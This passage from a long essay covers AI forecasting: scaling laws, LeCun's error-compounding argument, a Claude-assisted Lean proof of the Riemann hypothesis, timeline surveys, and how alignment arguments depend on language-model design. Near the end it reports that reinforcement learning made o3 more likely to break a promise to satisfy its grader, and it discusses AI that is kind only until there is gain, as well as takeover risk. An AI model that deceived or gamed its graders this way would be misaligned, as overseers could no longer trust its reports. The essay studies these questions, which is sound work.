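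A power law of this form would eventually reduce the loss to almost nothing, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers often add a minimum, L∞, that no amount of training can get below:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C can stand for model size, data or computation, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a law a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another. Carnot's argument for a limit on heat engines applied to every possible engine, whereas a scaling law is a pattern in measurements of particular networks and could be different for other networks.

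The general shape may hold more widely than the numbers. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random from point to point in a network, in this case one of 8,000 points. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, which fitted the results much better than an exponential curve did. So the pattern doesn't come only from human language. But the experiment used transformers, so it doesn't show that every kind of learning machine would behave this way.

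### Do errors compound?

Sceptics had a formula too. Yann LeCun helped to develop the neural networks that banks used from 1996 to read cheques, as Communications of the ACM recounts, so he was no opponent of deep learning. But he thought language models were "doomed" because they write one piece of text at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes his argument, which goes like this:

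1. Each new piece has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. An answer that has left this set never returns to it.
3. If the errors are independent, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 0.01, a model has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without an error and a 0.004 percent chance of getting through 1,000. If better training lowers e to 0.001, the model can take ten times as many steps before its chances drop to the same level, but they still approach zero as the answer gets longer.

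The arithmetic is right, but step 2 is a strong assumption. Suppose that at every step, a model that has gone wrong has a 20 percent chance of noticing and repairing the mistake. Its chance of being on a correct path after n steps is then

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

where r is the chance of repair. If r is 0, this becomes LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the result is very different:

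| Steps | Errors never repaired | 20 percent chance of repair at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

The formula also assumes that errors are independent of each other. A model might misunderstand one question in ten and write only nonsense in reply, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its average error rate would be 10 percent per piece, so the formula would give it a 0.003 percent chance of writing a correct answer of 100 pieces, even though it gets 90 percent of its answers right.

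LeCun's slides stated the assumption that errors are independent. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he admitted in a 2024 interview that this was a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that a model might instead correct itself as it goes.

Outside checks help even more. If a reliable test can tell only whether a whole 1,000-step answer is correct, a model with e = 0.01 will need about 23,000 attempts on average. If the test can check every 100 steps, the model will need an average of fewer than three attempts at each 100-step stretch, or about 27 such attempts in all. Ashby's thief gained in the same way from a lock whose dials click one at a time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, similarly accepts the algebra and argues that the important question is whether its assumptions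 fit the systems people actually run.

In software, errors clearly don't accumulate this way. By late 2026 the leading models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task involves thousands of steps, and a model makes many mistakes along the way, but it can run the code, read the error message and try again. LeCun's formula is more useful where mistakes can't be detected or undone. It isn't specific to language models, and applies equally to a monk who copies a long manuscript without checking it. People considered it relevant to these models because they believed the models couldn't recover from errors, which was at most a limitation of early ones.

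LeCun has also argued that language models are fairly safe because of a supposed limit on their abilities. The Decoder reports that he considers warnings about AI systems with their own goals exaggerated, because the danger arises only if systems become autonomous and language models can't truly plan. A model that works for a day without help makes this much less reassuring, whether or not its work counts as true planning. The argument holds only as long as models lack this ability, so people who found it comforting should have closely followed what models could do.

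### Parrots, Marcus and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings together bits of language according to how they tend to combine, without any reference to meaning.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A simple formula gives an estimate of about 78,600 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that for larger numbers too, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Aaronson (2026) titled a piece *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then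 had to explain to annoyed readers that he meant "stochastic parrots" ironically.

The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

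This is an extreme test of the compounding-error argument. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an irreparable error, the chance of 17 million correct lines would be about 4 in 100 million. Alpöge and Claude could produce a proof this long because Lean rejects faulty steps, which they could then replace.

If "parrot" means something that can only repeat what it has heard, the proof shows that Claude is not one, because there was no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis to repeat. The claim that Claude manipulates language without understanding it is harder to test with a proof. Lean also works entirely by rules about symbols, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers, so someone could accept the proof and still hold that claim. But many people had used the claim to predict what models can do, and it would no longer be much use for that.

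Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat about Cyc, had made more specific claims. According to Häggström, in September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that the company hoped AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. The accusation treats that ambition as unreasonable, though it isn't quite a prediction that AI would fail, and it gives no date. AI helped to solve the hypothesis about two years later.

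Others were surprised too. Häggström notes that a few days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a median chance of 60 percent that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. One early success doesn't refute that forecast, but if the chance were the same every year, it would be only about 6 percent a year.

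Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but gave three reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing. And few other fields can check answers so exactly. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

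His point about guidance is right for this proof, but less so for AI mathematics in general. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. His point about checking is much stronger. In Newell and Simon's terms, a language model generated possible answers and Lean tested them. This fits Marcus's old view that neural networks work best when combined with symbolic programs.

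Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison seems weak because Deep Blue could only play chess. Lean is also specialised, but Claude writes software and answers medical questions too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact about checking. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He and Marcus largely agree about why the proof was possible, but they disagree about how much important work has a good test. At least part of AI research does, because developers can quickly measure whether a change makes a model score higher. It is far harder to check whether a new idea for making AI safe will work on a much more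 capable system.

The proof also tested an older expectation that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be frightening in other ways. Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet such an AI, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Kasparov had made a similar assumption about chess. A few weeks after the proof, Claude had not become the kind of machine Sutherland imagined. But that is a short time, and Häggström fears that AI this good at mathematics will soon be good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly.

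### What people expected in 2026

Forecasts about AI continued to move with the latest models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* follows a group of people who have publicly estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, will arrive. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. People should respond to new models as evidence, but it is odd for one year's releases to move estimates of events years or decades away in one direction and the next year's to move them back.

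In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and the general public about the length of software tasks that AI can do. The evaluation group METR measures this by how long a task takes a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time:

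| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI can do eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey ended, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two forecasts. Models were often finishing day-long tasks by December, so the public's date of 2037 looks much too late, and the experts' date probably does too.

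The same experts were far more cautious about AGI. The survey defined it as AI that can outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100, and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The experts therefore expected AGI to arrive about 20 years after AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks. That is reasonable if most jobs are much harder to test and learn than programming, but less so if AI's programming skill helps developers make rapid progress on everything else.

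People who work at an AI company expect changes much sooner than the US public does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

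The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so the staff's forecasts don't simply reflect a higher opinion of present models. But among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and only 26 percent of the other adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. On Gigerenzer's account of tools and theories, heavy users of a tool should find bold ideas about it more plausible. The survey can't separate this explanation from two others: Anthropic's staff may know about unreleased models, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company.

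Sacher and colleagues found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group.

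## What can be inferred from the record of failed predictions?

Many early forecasts of human-level AI were wrong, and people often conclude that today's are probably wrong too. Whether that follows depends on how often past forecasters were wrong and about what. Several researchers have collected old forecasts to find out, but their collections have serious gaps.

### The 1972 survey

The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. As Muehlhauser gives the results, 27 percent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected them later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

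In Michie's 1972 survey, the experts who expected human-level AI by 1992 were wrong, as were those who expected it by 2022, while those who expected it later may still be right. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost all the surveys since. There seem to have been only about five possible answers, with none between 20 and 50 years, so somebody who expected 35 might have chosen 50. Even so, almost three-quarters of the experts thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, and they were right.

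The caution in the 1972 survey would surprise anyone who knows the period only from Simon's and Minsky's predictions. By then, some 16 years of disappointments had probably made researchers more cautious. A survey also reaches people who would never have published a forecast.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often 50 years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast.

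The popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying did badly when tested. The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the expected death.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model, so I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups. Both agreed that this was an error. A 2014 paper repeats the finding, so the correction applies to it too.

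When researchers sorted the forecasters by occupation, the groups looked fairly different. The table combines Armstrong's new analysis with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection. (AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on general intelligence.)

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date in forecasts since 2000 |
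|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The differences between the groups' forecasts don't show that any group is more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and some of the groups contain only six recent forecasts.

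Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed resembled their whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasts probably have the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose 30 people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time ten say 10 years, ten say 20 and ten say 30. By the end of 2010, 60 of the 90 forecasts have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up a third of the total but half of the failures, because short forecasts fail sooner. For the failures to resemble the whole collection, people's forecasting habits would have had to change over time.

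AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. However, all six forecasts made before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only once in 64 times, so the earliest public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

People who keep predicting human-level AI in 20 years aren't necessarily ignoring the evidence. If it had a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year, the median wait would always be another 20 years, however long people had already waited. The wait so far is still evidence about whether 3.4 percent is right. If that had been the chance every year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, there would be only about a 9 percent chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI.

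### Sixty-five forecasts from a few groups

AI Impacts cut the 95 forecasts to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results that had been entered as one person's opinion, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser then looked at who had made them:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and mostly knew one another through mailing lists.
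- 23 came from people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

That makes 46, or 71 percent of the total, and leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the others, but then the total would be 75 and the three groups would make up only 61 percent, not the "about 70%" he reports.)

An average of 65 forecasts sounds as if it should be quite reliable, because individual errors partly cancel out. But they cancel much less if people share the same ideas. If n forecasts have the same spread, and r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, then

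independent forecasts they are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 18 futurists would provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but people who spent years discussing the subject together probably chose their dates for similar reasons.

The average also depends on where the collectors looked for forecasts. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, assembled the original database. Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute created. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with other contacts, such as machine learning researchers, would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. The median dates for futurists and "others" are 71 years apart, so adding more people from one group could easily move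 the average by a decade or more.

Even a thorough search for predictions would find too many early dates for AI. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People are more likely to publish a surprising opinion than an ordinary one, and more likely to write about AI if they expect it soon. Someone writing a book about 2050 will mention AI if they expect it by then, but may not if they expect it in 2080. Collectors can also record only one side of a disagreement. The database once counted Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but not Mitchell Kapor's bet against it.

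AI Impacts estimates, from a rough comparison with surveys, that such biases make the median predicted date less than a decade too early. This error is fairly small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. The biases could have a much larger effect on which predictions people remember, because writers keep repeating the most extreme ones, including the dubious quotation attributed to Minsky in *Life*.

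### The pessimistic induction

The argument that every earlier era was wrong, so this one is too, resembles the pessimistic induction, a well-known argument in the philosophy of science. Many scientists and philosophers believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, since their success would otherwise be hard to explain. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that the history of science contains many successful theories that turned out to be false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid and the theory that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. The pessimistic induction concludes that our own successful theories will probably turn out to be false too.

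A list of failures can't show how common failure is. Suppose there are 1,000 old theories, of which 100 are true. All the true ones make successful predictions, and so do 5 percent of the false ones. A historian could then list 45 successful but false theories, which would look bad for science. Yet 69 percent of the successful theories (100 of 145) would be true, compared with 10 percent of all theories. To know whether success is a good sign of truth, we need to count the successful theories that lasted as well as the ones people gave up.

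Counting every forecast doesn't help much either when the forecasts are dates for AI. Until someone builds human-level AI, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, however sensible it was. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November 2026, and even the day before, everyone who had predicted an earlier date was wrong. An unbroken record of failure therefore can't show whether human-level AI is close or far off, because we would see the same record in both cases.

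The premise that every era was wrong is also doubtful. Most of the experts in the 1972 survey did not expect human-level AI soon, and the excitement about expert systems was mainly about commercial tools. It isn't even clear how many eras there are. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance that a run of failures will continue, is

chance of another failure = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

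If predictions failed in all four eras, Laplace's rule of succession would give an 83 percent chance of failure in the next one. If a historian divided the same events into two eras, the figure would be 75 percent, and with ten it would be 92 percent. The rule also assumes that the eras are alike in whatever causes failure, and people disagree about whether they are.

Philosophers who defend science often reply that part of a false theory can be true. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers, 2013) describes a strategy of looking for the parts responsible for a theory's success and checking whether we still accept them. For example, physicists kept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines after they gave up his assumption that heat is a fluid. But it's much easier to pick out the right parts afterwards, so Vickers considers a recipe for identifying at least some of them in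 advance. Forecasters need something similar, because knowing that some of their beliefs will last is of little use if they don't know which.

Differences between periods matter too. John Norton objects in *Realism* that the pessimistic induction discounts present evidence without looking at it. The objection is strong for AI, because more than a billion people now use programs that can converse about nearly anything, which were only a hope in 1970. But people in every era could name some impressive difference from the era before. Expert systems, for example, saved companies millions of dollars. A difference is a good reply to the induction only if it removes the cause of the earlier failure. Symbolic programs failed at many tasks because nobody could write down enough everyday knowledge, so it is relevant that language models learn such knowledge from text. This doesn't help with problems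 that had other causes, such as the difficulty of specifying a goal.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a related argument, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they know of. This works only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among the ones they have considered. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists came to accept, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held. Today's scientists have presumably failed to think of some too.

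Claude Shannon described the same difficulty in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, warning that technology forecasters predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. Newell and Simon's appeal to the lack of rival theories had the same weakness, since there might have been a better theory that nobody had thought of. But forecasters sometimes do think of the alternative and reject it. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum considered very large neural networks and dismissed them as wishful thinking.

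Both optimists and pessimists about AI risk sometimes argue that something is impossible because nobody has found a way to do it. Optimists may call a safeguard secure because it has withstood every attack they could think of, and pessimists may call alignment impossible because every proposed method fails. Both arguments leave out the attacks or methods nobody has thought of. The mistake is perhaps more dangerous with safeguards, because a capable machine might find an attack that people missed. A proof is less exposed to this problem. Minsky and Papert's theorem on exclusive-or covers every possible choice of weights for a single layer, including those nobody has tried, but it does not apply to networks with more layers.

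### Dates, methods and risks

A forecaster can be wrong about when machines will become intelligent and still be right about how it will happen or what could go wrong. Besides the dates from the survey, Michie's article contains claims of all three kinds.

Michie discussed a pair of sentences by the AI researcher Terry Winograd in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, and a translator may need to know which. Michie concluded that only knowledge-based systems, with an internal model of what a text is about, could solve machine translation. Like Lenat later, he was right about the need for knowledge, but he seems to have expected researchers to build it into a program, whereas neural networks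 eventually learned to translate from examples.

Michie reported that a working party at Lake Como in June 1972 feared that city dwellers would come to depend on computer networks for services such as electricity, police and banking, and that nobody would fully understand or control these systems any more. This worry doesn't depend on human-level AI or on any date, since Michie expected most of the networks to grow out of ordinary computing.

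The survey also included a question about whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The missed dates don't prove either side wrong, because the risk comes from machines that don't exist. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the Lake Como meeting, argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work, and that threats to their funding were one motive. If so, the missed dates had a practical effect. People who overestimate how much time they have may put off work on a risk they have correctly identified.

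Forecasts of dates are probably the least reliable of the three. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of AI gets one attempt and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from work and money, from insight. A project manager can roughly predict grind, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. The Metaculus estimate of 2035 did turn out to be about nine years too late.

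Claims about methods are easier to test, because researchers can try the method. Claims about risks vary more in how easily they can be tested. A warning about what will happen once a machine has certain abilities remains untested until such a machine exists. A missed date can't refute such a warning, but going unrefuted for a long time doesn't support it either, so its supporters still have to give reasons for it.

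### Predictions of impossibility

The record is at least as bad for people who said that machines would never do something. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that Dreyfus was remarkably right about the difficulties facing the programs of 1965, and for the right reasons, but wrong to suggest that digital computers were near their limit. An informed observer at the time would have had trouble predicting that Dreyfus would be right about those difficulties, since he was an outsider and the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, whose plans were far too optimistic, were the leading experts.

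Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 critique of AI that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem says that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. Muehlhauser replies that if human brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, it's unclear why machines can't. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in the same year that people can see the truth of these unprovable statements while machines can't. According to Armstrong and Sotala, this argument tacitly assumes that a real program would behave like an ideal reasoner that proves everything its rules allow. Real programs make mistakes and run out of time, much as people do.

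Taube also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, and then admitted that programs had learned to play checkers. Others made a milder version of this mistake by treating a weakness in the programs of their day as a permanent limit. A single counterexample refutes the claim that machines will never do a particular task, but no amount of waiting can confirm it, so the record of any set of such claims can only get worse with time.

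Predictions of "never" and "not soon" should be judged separately. John Pierce, who told the optimists in 1961 that he didn't know what would happen, made no error. People who said in 1972 that human-level AI was more than 20 years away were right, but that doesn't support the claim that it was impossible.

### What a fair sample would need

To find out how often general claims about machine minds fail, researchers would have to choose their sources before they knew how the claims turned out. They might take every article in certain journals or a random sample of people in the field. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, so researchers would need surveys to learn what most people in the field thought. But he knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005, and it is too late to run one.

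Anyone judging the record would need the original wording of each prediction, including any conditions. Simon's statement about "any work that a man can do" reads differently alongside his discussion of which jobs people would keep. Claims that AI would not arrive by some date should also count as predictions. Repeated claims by one person, or by a group of friends, should count for less than the same number of independent ones. A forecast whose date hasn't come should stay in the sample as undecided, because leaving it out would remove long-range forecasts and exaggerate the failure rate.

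Someone other than the forecaster has to decide which claims came true. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, each in a random order. The volunteers judged 42 percent of the statements they assessed to be true or weakly true, even with two extra years allowed. Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 as correct in his own review, or 86 percent. A score of 42 percent may be quite good, since many of the predictions were specific, but it is hard to tell how surprising they were in 1999 now that we know what happened. Ideally, judges would rate how likely each claim seemed from the evidence of its time before they learned the outcome.

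For claims that depend on technology, researchers would also have to record the reasons behind them. Two people might both have said in 1970 that machines would not soon understand speech, one because computers were too slow and the other because the task required too much knowledge. Faster computers would remove only the first reason. And since there have been only a few major changes of technology, even thousands of claims would provide just a few independent tests of what happens to an argument when the machines change.

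## Which current alignment arguments rest on how language models are built and trained?

People often use facts about language models to draw conclusions about the safety of AI in general. Five such arguments are common. Most are optimistic, and all are reasonable for the systems of 2026. Each depends on a particular feature of those systems, so one way to find its limits is to imagine a very capable AI without that feature.

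Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects somebody to build an AI like that. He thinks the first superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost everything) will learn more like a brain does and won't be a language model. That makes him the main critic of several of these arguments.

### Human text gives models human values

A language model learns by predicting what people write, so optimists expect it to pick up roughly human values. Byrnes largely accepts this for the models of the early 2020s. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" there itself. By contrast, someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns where the queue leads, but joins it only if they want ice cream or want to be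 like him. Pretraining requires no such desire, so the model picks up people's habits and desires along with their words.

The argument therefore needs imitation to be the main source of a model's behaviour. To show why he thinks it is, Byrnes made up some chances that a model would write a correct proof for a difficult problem:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
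| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings from people or AI | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, that gives pretraining about 95 percent of the credit. (Byrnes says 99 percent, but the numbers are only illustrative.)

However, the source of a model's abilities doesn't necessarily determine its values. A model can learn both how to lie and how to tell the truth from human text, and a small amount of later training may determine which it does. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to break a promise when it believed its grader wanted the task finished.

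Another weakness of training on people's approval is that raters can't distinguish kindness that lasts from kindness that stops when there is something to gain. Suppose 60 percent of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably kind, 1 percent is kind only until there is something to gain, and 39 percent is rude or incoherent. Ratings can remove the rude and incoherent part, which leaves 98.4 percent reliably kind and 1.6 percent conditionally kind. The ratio between the two is still 60 to 1, as it was when the model learned it from human text. Byrnes expects that training a model to succeed by any means will make the ratio worse.

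The pseudonymous post *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* adds that language models learn about human values long before they are capable enough to take over, so developers can ask a model during training whether the process is giving it bad drives. This argument depends on the order in which abilities appear, because an AI that learned to pursue goals before it learned to talk couldn't give a useful answer in time.

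If an AI didn't learn by imitating humans, developers would have to give it good values some other way, much as the early writers on alignment assumed. The AI wouldn't necessarily have bad values, but imitation would no longer be a reason to expect good ones. The harder case is an AI that begins with imitation and then learns a great deal from rewards. One reader of Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) suggested that an optimist would expect such an AI to keep human-like goals because it started with imitation. That may be right, but nobody knows how much reinforcement learning it would take to undo the effect of that start.

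### Tests still describe the model after release

Tests run before a model's release are informative partly because users get the same weights that the developers tested. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, because a model that failed more often would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. This holds if users' requests resemble the tests and the model hasn't changed since.

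Continual learning would invalidate the assumption that the model in use is the same as the one that was tested. A continually learning AI keeps learning while people use it, in the strongest version by permanently changing its own weights. If 10,000 copies each learned from a different employer, they would soon become 10,000 different systems, none exactly matching the tested model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that such an AI might not understand something during testing but work it out later. Its aims could also change, because it would keep thinking of new options and new ways to describe the world.

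Checking samples of its work would also become harder. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy for a start-up. A supervisor who inspects one decision in 1,000 can't judge that decision without learning most of what the AI has learned, so sampling saves little effort.

Continual learning would help in one respect, however, by letting an AI learn from rewards and correct its mistakes straight away. A model with fixed weights can repeat a mistake until its developer retrains it. Byrnes thinks continual learning makes unfamiliar situations much less worrying, except when an action is irreversible or the AI deliberately avoids trying something.

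AI researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and didn't expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

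A weaker form of continual learning leaves the weights unchanged. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models that write notes to themselves and read them in later sessions. The method is imperfect, since one model, Kimi K2.5, tended to treat any note as important and mention it where it wasn't relevant. But it shows that fixed weights were never quite enough to make behaviour predictable, because a model with a year of notes may act differently from the one the testers saw. At least people can read the notes, delete them, or give them to a tester along with the model.

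If an AI's weights keep changing, testing is still worthwhile but has to continue for as long as the AI is in use. Developers could save a copy every week, rerun the tests and go back to an earlier copy if something went wrong. This plan is reasonable if the AI changes slowly, but poor if it could do irreversible damage between two tests.

### Computation makes AI governable

Training a leading language model takes enormous data centres that few companies can afford and that governments can find. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation as a test, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that the need for computation also limits the number of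 competing groups and leaves them more staff for safety. It argues that if progress depended mainly on clever algorithms, more groups could join the race and each would need all its people to keep up.

The argument holds only if dangerous AI requires a lot of computation, and better algorithms are already reducing the amount required. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes collects three estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls, and they imply that it halves every six to eight months. At eight months, a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.6 × 10²³ four years later, a 64th as much. The newest models would still cross the threshold as long as companies kept spending more, but models with the abilities that first worried the lawmakers would not.

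The threshold also counts only the computation used in training. It leaves out the computation a model uses while working on an answer, which has become an important source of ability. The Act partly allows for such changes, since the European Commission can designate models below the threshold and revise the number. But regulators first have to know that a model exists, which is much easier when models need huge data centres.

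Byrnes expects a far bigger change, guessing that a brain-like AI would need about a thousandth of the training computation that language models needed in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²², or one 500th of the EU threshold. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence, and monitoring every large data centre would help only a little.

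He also worries about the politics. Campaigns against AI have focused on language models, and researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful can say that they dislike language models too.

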